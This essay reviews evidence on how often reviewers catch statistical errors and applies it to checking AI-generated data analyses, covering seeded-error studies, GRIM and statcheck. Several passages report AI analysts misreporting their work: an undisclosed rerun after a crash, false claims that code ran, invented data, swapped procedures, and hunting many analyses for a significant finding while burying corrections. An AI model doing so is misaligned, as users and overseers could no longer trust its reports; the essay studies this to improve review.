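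Other researchers found similar rates. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two, or 25%. One group did not know it was in a study, and there were no significant differences between groups. This is mildly reassuring, since reviewers might behave differently when they know they are being tested.

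For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a manuscript about an invented trial of the drug propranolol for migraine. They included ten major and 13 minor errors and sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who reviewed it, 199 made a recommendation.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
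| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

On a weighted average, reviewers caught 34% of the major errors. More worryingly, 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers can check for this fault, which the octreotide paper also had, without data or code.

Adding reviewers helps less than these averages suggest. If each major error had a 29% chance of detection and reviewers worked independently, two reviewers would find about half of the errors between them and three would find 64%. But Schroter and colleagues found that some errors are easier to catch than others. As an invented example, suppose every reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of three errors and an 8% chance of finding each of the other six. One reviewer still finds 29% on average, but two find only 41% and three 47%. When reviewers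 tend to miss the same errors, their mistakes are correlated, and their agreement is weak evidence that an analysis is correct.

Most reviewers were better at rejecting these papers than at listing their errors. That may be enough for a journal, but someone using an AI analyst usually wants a corrected analysis. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, so an AI that fixed only the errors they listed would leave more than six in place. Finding one serious error is therefore a reason to re-examine the whole analysis.

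### Nobody seems to have tested statisticians alone

The reviewers in these studies were mostly generalists. Schroter and colleagues spread reviewers with postgraduate training in statistics evenly across their groups but did not test a group of statisticians. Smaller seeded-error studies have used hospital residents, in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, and attendees of a reviewing workshop, in *Quality of the reviews submitted by attendees of a workshop on peer*. No seeded-error study appears to have tested statisticians alone, so the 30% figure should not be applied to them.

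The indirect evidence on whether statistical training helps reviewers catch errors is mixed. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, examined 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers and found that formal training in statistics did not predict how highly editors rated the reviews. But *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites data in which a background in statistics or epidemiology did predict better ratings. Neither result shows whether trained reviewers catch more errors, because an editor can rate a review highly without knowing what it missed. Statisticians are probably better at finding a wrong unit of analysis, and the trial by Cobo and colleagues shows that adding a statistician improves reporting, but nobody knows what share of errors statisticians catch.

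### Reviewers are easier on positive results

How many errors reviewers catch also depends on whether a paper reports a positive result. Emerson, Warme and colleagues sent each of 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. According to a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version. They rated the methods of the positive version higher, although the methods were identical, and were more likely to recommend publishing it.

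An organisation reviewing an AI-generated analysis can keep the results from influencing the reviewer's judgement of the methods more easily than a journal can. It can give the reviewer the question, design, plan and code first, and hold back the results until the reviewer has written down a judgement of the methods. The reviewer then needs the results to judge the conclusions.

### What training adds

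After reviewers had assessed the first paper, Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned them to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The reviewers assessed a second paper two to three months after the training. It was apparently harder, since untrained reviewers found an average of only 2.13 of its nine major errors. Those given the package found 3.14, and those who attended the workshop found 2.96.

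On the third paper, about six months later, the figures were 3.37 and 3.18 against 2.71. The differences were not significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier scores and the number of comparisons, and they concluded that there was no longer evidence of a benefit.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a systematic review of ten randomised trials with evidence up to April 2022, is slightly more favourable to training. Trained reviewers caught an average of 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained ones 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). These figures come from a single trial with 418 reviewers and almost certainly describe Schroter's third paper, with the two trained groups combined. The loss of significance in the original report was therefore poor evidence that the effect had disappeared. The gain is still small, however,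 and Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as low.

Training had a clearer effect on recommendations. On the second paper, 92% of the package group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained reviewers. Because all the test papers deserved rejection, these results do not show whether training made reviewers better judges or just harsher.

### What statistical reviewers say they meet

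*Common statistical and research design problems in manuscripts submitted to high-impact medical journals* (Fernandes-Taylor, Hyun and colleagues, 2011) reports a 2008 survey of editors and statistical reviewers at 38 leading journals on which statistical problems were most important. Twenty-five people from 20 journals answered, and they handled an average of 47 manuscripts a month.

Clustered data, where several observations come from the same patient or hospital, drew the most attention. Authors often analysed these observations as if they were independent. Respondents also complained that authors did not say how much data was missing, or filled the gaps badly. One common method, last observation carried forward, reuses a patient's final measurement for every later visit, as if the patient's condition stopped changing when they dropped out.

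Another problem was the careless use of propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient would receive a treatment, given what the researchers know about that patient. Comparing treated and untreated patients with similar scores can remove differences in things the researchers measured, such as age, but not in things they didn't measure, and it can worsen the bias from those unmeasured differences.

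The survey had only 25 respondents, and they could name only problems they had noticed. One worried that, since basic and easily identified errors were still common, analyses using more complex methods probably contained errors that reviewers could not test for. The survey is therefore a better guide to the problems specialists notice in a manuscript than to all the problems in it. It still suggests good opening questions for a reviewer of AI-generated analysis, such as what one row of the data represents, whether some rows belong together, and how many rows the analyst dropped.

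### Criticisms that are wrong

Bacchetti (2002), in *Peer review of statistics in medical research*, described the opposite failure, in which reviewers find statistical flaws that are not there. Much of the debate that followed was about sample size. One reader, Merrick Zwarenstein, had papers rejected because his trials recruited fewer patients than planned. Bacchetti argued that once the results are in, a confidence interval shows the remaining uncertainty directly. Adding a power calculation encourages people to read a p-value above 0.05 as proof of no difference.

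A reviewer of the octreotide trial would be right to object to the words "equally effective", but wanting the paper rejected because it had 100 patients instead of 1,800 would be the mistake Bacchetti described. An interval from −7 to 19 is still information that other researchers can combine with later trials.

Altman, writing with David Moher and Kenneth Schulz, agreed that missing a recruitment target is no reason to reject a paper. But they wanted authors to report any power calculation made beforehand, because it indicates which outcome the trial was designed to test and makes it harder to promote a different one afterwards. Bacchetti replied that authors could simply state the planned outcomes, and pointed out that they could easily supply a calculation they had never done in advance. His answer seems better for AI-generated analysis, because a dated analysis plan fixes the outcomes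 more reliably than a power calculation that an AI can write at any time.

Unfounded demands can also make a study worse. David Horrobin, research director of a drug company, described ethics committees that insisted on power calculations for pilot studies of drugs nobody had yet given to the kind of patient being studied. The company had no basis for the numbers, but one committee withheld approval until the company produced them.

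Many false criticisms probably start when a reviewer treats a matter of judgement as a definite error. *Data integrity in Prosthodontics* (Kalra, Thamke and colleagues, 2026) repeats Bacchetti's warning about spurious criticism, but its audit of 41 dental studies arguably contains an example. The audit faults 60% of the studies for using methods such as the t-test, which compares two averages, without checking the methods' assumptions, and it recommends a formal test of whether the data follow a bell curve. Many statisticians would object that such a test often misses serious departures in small samples and flags harmless ones in large samples. Altman classed the use of these methods on data that do not follow a bell curve as a matter of judgement.

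Nobody appears to have measured what share of statistical criticisms are wrong. Day and colleagues found contradictions between regular reviewers and methodologists, which suggests that the share is not negligible. Seeded-error studies have not supplied a figure because every test paper contained errors. An organisation that reviews many AI-generated analyses could mix in some with known errors and some that an expert has verified, then count the errors its reviewers miss and the false alarms they raise.

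### How likely a reader is to find each type of error

The table lists errors roughly in order, from those a reader of the report is most likely to find to those that leave no trace in it. Entries without a number are estimates based on how much of the error is visible in the report.

| Type of error | Chance that a reader finds it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biased randomisation that the authors describe | About half | Generalists in the study by Schroter and colleagues |
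| Wrong unit of analysis or ignored clustering | Fair for a specialist, if the report gives the numbers of patients and measurements | Specialists often mention it to Fernandes-Taylor and colleagues; no detection rate |
| Numbers that contradict each other | Fair if the reader recalculates them, otherwise low | No detection rate; the octreotide interval reached print |
| Conclusion that the results do not support | About a third | Generalists in the study by Baxt and colleagues |
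| Missing information about methods or results | About a fifth | Reviewers of randomised trials, cited in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* |
| Weak justification for doing the study | Low | Generalists in the study by Schroter and colleagues |
| Tests that the analyst ran and did not report | Very low | One report gives no sign of them, as with the NHANES papers |
| Coding or data-preparation mistake behind a correct description | Close to zero | The description looks the same with or without the mistake |

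## Knowing where AI-generated analyses go wrong

Tests of AI analysts in 2026 found many coding mistakes hidden by a correct description of the method. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced such mistakes through a whole medical analysis in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*. They had an AI model repeat a published study and compared its work with the original code and results.

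### Twenty-seven runs on one dataset

The published study followed 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. Doctors at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London treated the eyes with injections and measured vision as the number of letters a patient could read on a chart. The study covered 118,255 clinic visits and had three outcomes: how long an eye took to reach 70 letters, how long it stayed at that level, and how long it took to fall to 35 letters or fewer.

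Wu and colleagues gave the data to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three modes. In Chat mode, the model can only converse and can't run scripts by itself. In Code mode, it writes files and runs code on the user's computer. Cowork mode gives it the most freedom, including the choice of programming language.

The instructions also had three levels of detail. At the least detailed level, the model received the data and a description of the variables, and had to propose two research questions. At the second level, it received the three outcomes, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. At the most detailed level, it received a finished plan based on the published methods. Three independent repetitions of each combination made 27 runs. Eighteen included an analysis, and 17 of those finished.

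### Questions and plans

The model's 18 research questions were respectable. Two graders gave them an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty. About a third were about whether an eye had received its full initial course of injections, which is the most conspicuous yes-or-no variable in the data. The more original questions, such as one on ethnic disparities, scored only 2.0 for feasibility because the dataset lacked the variables needed to answer them. (The paper's breakdown by theme adds up to 19 questions, and it gives two different accounts of which mode proposed what, so its comparison of modes is unreliable at this stage.)

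All nine analysis plans chose suitable methods: Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate what share of eyes has reached an outcome by each point in time even if some patients leave early, and Cox regression, which estimates how a patient's characteristics change the rate at which the outcome occurs. The plans had some gaps. One said only that the number of injections "may be used" in the model, and the three plans from Code mode were nearly identical and had the same omissions. But a reviewer who saw only the plans would have found little to object to.

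### What went wrong in the code

The Kaplan–Meier results were very consistent. For the first outcome, every completed run gave a median time to 70 letters of 2.03 or 2.04 years. Most of the problems were in the Cox models and the rules for which eyes to include.

The main number from a Cox model is the hazard ratio. In the published study it was 1.434 for every five letters of initial vision, so an eye that started five letters better reached 70 letters at a 43% higher rate. The table compares the runs with the published analysis of that outcome.

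| Error | Runs | Effect on the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary in the rule for including eyes | Seven of the nine that wrote their own plan | 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978; medians and most hazard ratios hardly changed |
| Number of injections included in the model formula | All eight completed runs that received a plan excluding it | Hazard ratio between 1.22 and 1.26 in four runs, correct in the other four |
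| Follow-up split into too many rows | One | Concordance of 0.867 instead of 0.749 |
| Vision measured per letter, not per five letters | Five | Hazard ratio of 1.075, which is equivalent to the published one |
| Undisclosed rerun after a crash | One | Concordance of 0.700, from a different script than the reported one |

The boundary error came from using "more than" where the published code had "at least". This dropped every eye exactly on the boundary, 184 eyes or 3% of the total. It did little harm in this dataset, but losing the patients on a boundary can bias the result if they are unusual, for example because they recovered immediately.

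Including the number of injections was potentially more serious. An eye that takes five years to improve can receive many more injections than one that improves in five months, so the total partly records the outcome it is supposed to explain. The plan excluded this variable and gave the reason. In the four runs with a biased hazard ratio, the 43% advantage shrank to between 22% and 26%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the injection count, but four other runs with the same fault got the hazard ratio right, so how each run coded the variable must also matter. The paper is unclear about what the fault was. Its text says that the plan excluded the variable, while a note to its results table calls it a required variable that the model failed to treat as changing over time.

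Concordance measures how well a model ranks patients, and is roughly the share of pairs in which the model correctly predicts who will reach the outcome first. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. To handle characteristics that change over time, an analyst splits each eye's follow-up into intervals, with one row per interval. One Cowork run used Python instead of R and produced 83,088 rows where the published analysis had 35,949. The extra rows inflated the concordance and made the model look far better than it was. Nobody could have found the error from the reported concordance alone, but a reviewer who knew how many rows to expect could have spotted it at once.

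A reader who notices the unit error can easily correct it by raising 1.075 to the fifth power, which gives 1.436. A doctor who is used to the five-letter scale and misses the error might read 1.075 as a 7.5% advantage for every five letters and conclude that initial vision hardly matters.

In the run that crashed, the plan treated vision as a number but the code sorted it into categories, and the script failed. The model fixed the problem, ran the analysis again and summarised the new results without mentioning the change. The numbers in its summary were real, but they did not come from the script a reviewer would have received.

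### From the numbers to the text

In nearly all runs, the numbers in the model's results text matched the software's log. A clinician rated 17 narrative summaries and found eight fully satisfactory, seven with minor problems and two with serious ones.

One of the serious errors was a claim that the drug aflibercept helped more eyes reach 70 letters, although the published study had found no such effect. The other came from the run with too many rows, which also reversed the direction of a hazard ratio for the second outcome. The model wrote that better initial vision was "paradoxically" associated with a shorter period of good vision. This result should have prompted a check of the code, but the model presented it as a finding.

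According to the paper's results table, seven of the eight satisfactory summaries were also based on faulty code. Three came from runs that had lost 184 eyes and four from runs that had put the injection count in the formula. The clinician had judged the text against the published paper, and in these seven runs the faults had barely changed the main numbers. So even an expert who knew the right answer, when checking the final text, approved summaries based on code that would be unsafe to reuse on other data.

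### A good plan did not predict correct code

The two plans that Wu and colleagues considered the best of the nine led to the worst analyses. One led to the run that crashed. The other explicitly excluded the injection count, but the code included that count and produced a hazard ratio of 1.329. The vaguest plan led to the right number of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427. Nine plans are too few to show that detail and accuracy are unrelated in general, but they show that a reviewer cannot assume the code is correct because the plan is good.

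Detailed plans still helped. When the model received a finished plan, seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes, compared with two of nine when it wrote its own. (According to the paper's text, all eight did, but its table lists 5,809 eyes for one of them.) Wu and colleagues suggest that the model follows instructions to do something more reliably than instructions to leave something out. This explanation is plausible, though it is based on one repeated mistake, and a reviewer can easily act on it by checking the model formula for each variable the plan excludes.

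### Repeated runs made the same mistakes

Taking the majority result of several runs, an obvious way to check an AI analyst, would have given the wrong number of eyes here. Of the nine runs with their own plans, seven arrived at 5,794 eyes and two at the correct 5,978. The three Code runs agreed on the number of eyes, the unit and the hazard ratio, and a user might have taken that agreement as confirmation. These errors are correlated, like those of reviewers who all overlook the same flaw, but here the runs all came from a single model.

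Repetition still catches mistakes that vary from run to run. With a finished plan, the three Code runs gave hazard ratios of 1.264, 1.436 and 1.430, and anyone comparing them would have looked for the cause. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also found differences between runs with identical settings, and recommends repeating the analysis many times and using models from at least two providers. It tested only one task on one dataset, and the models had no opportunity to revise their code. Agreement between runs of the same model is weak evidence that the answer is right. A second provider's model might have set the boundary correctly, but neither study tested that.

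### How far these results reach

The study tested one model on one dataset that people had already cleaned, and repeated each combination three times. The modes also differed in their tools, so the study cannot show why one did better than another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

The model could also recall some of the original study's published results without seeing any files, including the 5,978 eyes and the hazard ratio of 1.43. It evidently did not copy them, since it reported 5,794 eyes in most of the runs where it wrote its own plan. But its prior exposure to the study may have guided its choice of methods, so its plans might be weaker for a question that nobody has published on.

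The published analysis was imperfect too. It treated eyes from the same patient as independent, which is like counting 100 patients' legs as 200 people. Several variables also violated Cox regression's assumption that a characteristic changes the rate by the same factor throughout follow-up. The AI runs repeated the first flaw and none tested the assumption, but both omissions counted as correct in a comparison with the published numbers. When Wu and colleagues later asked for diagnostic checks, the model carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. *Prompt engineering for accurate statistical reasoning with large language models* had found the same pattern in older models.

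### Silent errors in other tests

Errors that leave a normal-looking result are also common outside this dataset. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which an AI data analyst scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), the system gave a plausible but wrong answer without reporting a failure, even though it repeatedly checked its own work. Additional checks during code execution reduced these silent errors from 405 to 289 across 1,054 tasks, still more than a quarter of the tasks.

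*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) asked AI systems to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Of the programs that ran, 65% gave a wrong answer in the worst of four set-ups and 21% in the best. Most of the improvement came from selecting the right part of the data. The main remaining errors were wrong units and wrongly shaped tables. A second attempt fixed about 70% of failing programs, whether or not the model saw a diagnosis of the failure. Retrying helps with crashes, but a program that runs and gives a wrong answer does not trigger a second attempt.

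*Ascent* (2026) describes similar problems from real use of a system for hospital data. Queries ran without failing but used the wrong population, start date or unit, such as counting billing records instead of hospital stays. The developers' experts found these errors mostly by asking whether the numbers were medically plausible. That check works for a count of zero or a tenfold excess, but it would not have revealed 184 missing eyes.

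GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model from OpenAI, made a larger mistake in *BIABench* (2026), a test on microscope images. It reported processing all 27 image stacks and measuring 1,609 cell nuclei. This was about an eighth of the correct number, apparently because it had merged neighbouring nuclei. It had also produced 27 images that would have revealed the problem, but it never opened them. A reviewer who sees that a check exists should therefore also ask whether a person or program looked at the result.

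### Searching many analyses for a finding

A correct analysis can mislead if the analyst chose it for its result. This was the problem with the 28 NHANES papers on depression, and AI analysts make it much cheaper to search for such an analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each run fitted 100 statistical models and selected one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

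Miao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 four questions to answer with real data, including whether coffee affects health, using NHANES. They instructed the model to be rigorous in every run, but a short paragraph also told it what it believed about the question. Results from runs with opposite beliefs were nearly identical at first, diverged as the model explored the data, and diverged further when it chose what to report. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even when the researchers scrambled the data so that there was nothing to find.

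The reports looked sound. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160. In a sample of 40, three experts read each summary, and 31 got a pass from at least two of them. The experts could judge the chosen analysis but could not see the other 99 analyses.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a larger experiment with older models, three datasets and 4,946 runs. An AI auditor with access to the full record of each run rejected a third of the runs. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the instructions openly encouraged a search for support than when they were most sceptical. Instructions that only described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

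Later models seem to resist stated beliefs better. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the immigration question and found that a stated belief changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. But when told to look for supporting results, Claude declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, though its estimates hardly changed. Claude had left out the rule for turning a set of estimates into a conclusion, such as requiring four of six to be significant. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the conclusion with the full set of estimates, if the report includes them.

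Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested current models in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They reproduced the effect of stated beliefs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. For a test closer to an everyday request, they simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any of the outcomes. They asked the model to explore the data and provide one "compelling, defensible finding".

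A single planned test would be significant in 5% of such datasets. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of them, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. If the 18 outcome measurements were independent, testing each one once would produce at least one significant result in 60% of datasets (1 − 0.95¹⁸). GPT-6-Luna must therefore have searched further, for example among subgroups. Its code was not the problem, because when Gunsilius and colleagues ran its chosen analyses on fresh data without an effect, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant, as expected.

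Three of the four models corrected nearly all their significant results for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300 by their own count. But the corrected p-value appeared in the opening of the report for only 7% to 25% of the significant findings, depending on the model. Someone who reads only the opening would usually see a false finding without its correction.

The request invited a search, and no human group did the same task, so these percentages are not error rates for AI analysis in general. Behaviour also varied with the task. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most significant of about 30 results, and its choice of analysis did not depend on the p-value.

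### Measuring how much the search mattered

An AI analyst can repeat its search on demand, which a human author cannot, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value. They draw many random subsamples of the data and run the originally chosen analysis on each. Some subsamples give a p-value at least as low as the reported one, and the rest give a higher one. The AI then starts afresh on subsamples of both kinds, without seeing its earlier work. If a₁ is the share of favourable subsamples on which it chooses the same analysis again, and a₀ is the share of unfavourable ones, the corrected p-value is

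p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

If the two shares are equal, the choice did not depend on the result and p stays the same. In the minimum-wage example, GPT-6-Luna reported p = 0.025. It chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, so the corrected value is 0.025 × 0.126 / (0.025 × 0.126 + 0.975 × 0.072), or about 0.043.

In the simulated trial, the correction reduced false findings from 98% to 5%. But it took many further runs, 640 for each analysis in that test and 3,000 for the minimum-wage example. It also misses more real effects than a test fixed in advance. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the fixed test detected the effect in 79% of datasets and the corrected search in 50%. If the question is known beforehand, it is better to fix the analysis before the AI sees the data.

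### Comparison with human authors

Many of these errors are familiar from medical journals. Reviewers quoted in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) found that one AI system had run 159 tests at the 0.05 level without correcting for multiple testing. They also found data leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into the variables used to predict it. Ignored clustering, unchecked assumptions and overstated conclusions are equally old problems. Disagreement among competent analysts is not new either. Human teams once studied whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found a positive conclusion in 76% of their reports and 86% of AI analyses of the same data. The AI conclusions formed two tight clusters, while the human ones were spread more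 evenly, which is another reason not to treat several AI runs as a panel of independent experts.

Errors in arithmetic, copying and the naming of methods are probably rarer in AI-generated papers than in human ones. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* lists miscalculated degrees of freedom and implausible confidence intervals among the faults of earlier models. Current systems usually write code and leave the calculation to statistical software, and the runs in the study by Wu and colleagues named suitable methods and copied nearly every number correctly. This is an inference from a small number of tests, since no study appears to have compared how often these errors occur in human and AI papers. If it is right, reviewers who mainly look for errors like the one in the octreotide interval will find fewer than before.

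Silent coding faults existed before AI, but the person who wrote the code usually also wrote the paper, or worked with the person who did, and might have doubted a result that made no medical sense. An AI analyst can write a fluent explanation of the same result within seconds. Some of its other failures have no close equivalent in honest human work. The reviewers of the biomarker systems reported invented data and false claims that code had run successfully. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on biological data, found that in some failed runs the systems had used prior knowledge instead of the data, and in others they had replaced the requested procedure with a different one. A person who did these things would normally know it, but the user of an AI analyst may not.

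Reviewers of AI-generated analysis need information that medical authors rarely had to supply. They should ask how many rows remained after each step, which variables were in the final formula, which script produced the reported numbers, and how many analyses the AI ran before it chose this one. The answers should come from the code and logs, because the AI's account may omit a rerun or a discarded analysis.

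## Checking the report against its own numbers and its plan

Some errors show up in the report itself, before anyone asks for code or logs. Its numbers may be incompatible with each other, or its results may differ from what the analysis plan specified. Most research on checking numbers comes from psychology, where papers report tests in a format that software can read. The best evidence on comparing reports with plans comes from medical trials.

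### Impossible averages

The simplest check, GRIM (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means), needs only an average and the number of people it was calculated from. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) explains it with an invented experiment on whether a soft drink makes students more willing to believe that pigs can fly. Twenty-eight students had the drink and rated their belief with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the report gives their average as 5.19.

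The sum of 28 whole numbers is a whole number. Since 5.19 × 28 is 145.32, the closest possible sums are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 to 5.21, so no set of whole-number answers can average 5.19. Such errors are easy to make. Brown and Heathers also printed what the invented researchers should have reported, including an average of 4.27 for the 27 students in the control group, which is also impossible because 115/27 rounds to 4.26 and 116/27 to 4.30.

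With 28 people, an average can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so mistyping the decimals at random has a 72% chance of producing an impossible average. With 75 people the chance falls to 25%, and from 100 people upwards practically every average passes. Percentages can be checked the same way, and those printed to one decimal place are testable up to about 1,000 people. The octreotide trial had 50 patients per group, so only even whole percentages were possible. It reported 84% and 90%, which both pass.

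*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes when the test gives false alarms. The test does not work for continuous measurements, such as pain marked on a line or an age calculated from a date of birth. It also fails if the checker uses the wrong number of people, for instance because some of them skipped a question. If a paper being checked prints a mean of 3.4, the checker needs to know whether that means 3.40, because a mean from 16 people can round to 3.4 but not to 3.40.

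When each participant's score is an average of several answers, a GRIM check has to multiply the number of participants by the number of answers per score. One critic applied GRIM to small experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, and several averages looked impossible. The experimenters replied that each man's score was itself the average of two or three ratings. After the number of men was multiplied by two or three, some of those averages turned out to be possible.

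The GRIM result can even depend on the rounding rule. In a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, 40 people per group answered eight yes-or-no questions, and one reported average was 5.67. The nearest possible average is 227/40, or exactly 5.675, which normally rounds up to 5.68. The 2026 commentary counts this as a borderline failure. Brown and Heathers allowed such values to round either way, so they would have passed it. The journal later retracted the paper after concerns about its data and p-values, but the GRIM result alone was weak evidence.

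When Brown and Heathers tried the GRIM test on 260 psychology articles, only 71 had numbers it could check, and 36 of those contained at least one apparently impossible value. They requested data for the 21 most serious cases and received it, or enough information to check, for nine. All nine had reporting errors. In six, a wrong or unclear number of participants was at least part of the cause, such as when the text still counted people who had been excluded from the analysis. Another author had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet formula. A failed GRIM test is therefore a good reason to ask authors about their numbers but not enough to accuse them of misconduct.

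### Recomputing p-values

A program can recalculate a p-value from other numbers that a paper often prints beside it. The best-known program is statcheck, which Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues ran on 30,717 articles for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015). Suppose a paper compares two groups of 15 people and reports "t(28) = 2.20, p = .01". Here t is the difference between the group means divided by its standard error, and 28 is the degrees of freedom, which for this test is the number of people minus two.

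1. The program converts the article to plain text.
2. It searches for test results in the American Psychological Association's format and extracts the test statistic (2.20), the degrees of freedom (28) and the p-value (0.01).
3. It recalculates the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which gives about 0.036.
4. It compares the two p-values, allowing for rounding. A printed 2.20 could stand for anything from 2.195 to 2.205, but that only moves the p-value between 0.036 and 0.037, so the program flags the result as inconsistent.

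Both 0.01 and 0.036 are below 0.05, so the result is significant either way. If the paper had printed 0.06, the recalculated value would have changed the result from non-significant to significant, and statcheck would have classified the mismatch as a gross inconsistency. The program normally assumes a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction. It accepts a one-sided p-value if the article mentions such tests, but here that value would be 0.018, which doesn't match the printed 0.01 either.

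The program cannot identify which number is wrong. The t-value might be a misprint for 2.76, in which case 0.01 was right. Nuijten explained in an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *The Integrity of Psychological Research* that large mismatches are sometimes only typing errors. She is more suspicious when a paper reports a p-value below 0.05 and the recalculated value is 0.06, because the authors may have rounded down to get published.

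Nuijten and colleagues found readable tests in 16,695 of the articles. About half of these articles (49.6%) had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency. Only 9.7% of individual p-values were inconsistent and 1.4% grossly so, but a typical article reported about 11 tests and so had many chances to contain an error. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%). This may be because researchers check unwelcome results more carefully, or because journals prefer papers whose errors made a result significant.

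Medical papers may not be very different. Nuijten and colleagues cite an earlier study by García-Berthou and Alcaraz of 44 papers, which Nuijten and colleagues class as medical, where 11.5% of p-values were inconsistent. They also report that 31.5% of those papers had at least one error. That figure fails GRIM, because the closest possible share, 14 of 44, is 31.8%. The most likely explanation is a harmless one, that the figure is an average of two journals' percentages.

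Many of these errors have little effect on a reader's conclusions. Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)³*, point out that misprinting a test statistic as 1.70 instead of 1.07 does not usually affect the rest of the analysis. But the same slip in a relative risk, which compares how often something happens in two groups, would turn a 7% increase into a 70% one, and somebody might later use that figure to set policy.

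### Journals that adopted statcheck

*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two psychology journals that had adopted statcheck with two similar journals that had not. It covered over 7,000 articles from before and after the change, containing more than 147,000 test results. Inconsistencies, including those that changed whether a result was significant, fell considerably more steeply at the journals that used statcheck.

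This is better evidence than the before-and-after study at *JAMA* because it includes comparison journals, and Nuijten and Wicherts registered their analysis in advance. But the journals chose whether to adopt the program, and those that did may also have tightened other rules. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, doubts the result because of the program's limitations. If authors respond to a flag by moving the result into a table, where statcheck rarely finds it, the error count falls without any correction. This seems unlikely to explain the whole decline, since correcting a p-value is usually just as easy.

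### The dispute over false alarms

Schmidt objected to statcheck in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), after an automated project publicly flagged two of his papers. In the first, statcheck read 86 of 98 tests and flagged 18, of which four were real mistakes and 14 false alarms. In the second, it found one real mistake and raised 16 false alarms.

The main cause was the Huynh–Feldt correction, which raises the p-value because the ordinary one can be too small when researchers measure the same people repeatedly. Schmidt had followed the custom of printing the corrected p-value next to the original degrees of freedom, so the numbers did not match. Corrections for multiple testing can cause the same problem, so the check may flag an author who properly corrects a p-value and pass one who neglects to.

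The two sides disagreed about how often this happens. Nuijten and colleagues found the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction, in only 0.3% of the articles in their sample. Schmidt found it in 7.6% of about 800 papers on his computer. His papers were not a random sample, but the gap is hard to explain by chance.

They also disagreed about accuracy. According to an encyclopedia article reproduced by EPFL, a Swiss university, the developers concluded in 2017 that the program identified errors correctly over 95% of the time. Schmidt used the developers' data to argue that it found only 52% of the real inconsistencies. Both figures can be right. Of 1,120 tests, the program correctly flagged 29, wrongly flagged 19 and missed an estimated 27, so it was right about 1,074 of them, or 96%. But only 56 tests were really inconsistent, so a program that never flagged anything would have been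 right 95% of the time. It is more useful to know that about 60% of the program's flags were correct and that it missed nearly half of the real errors.

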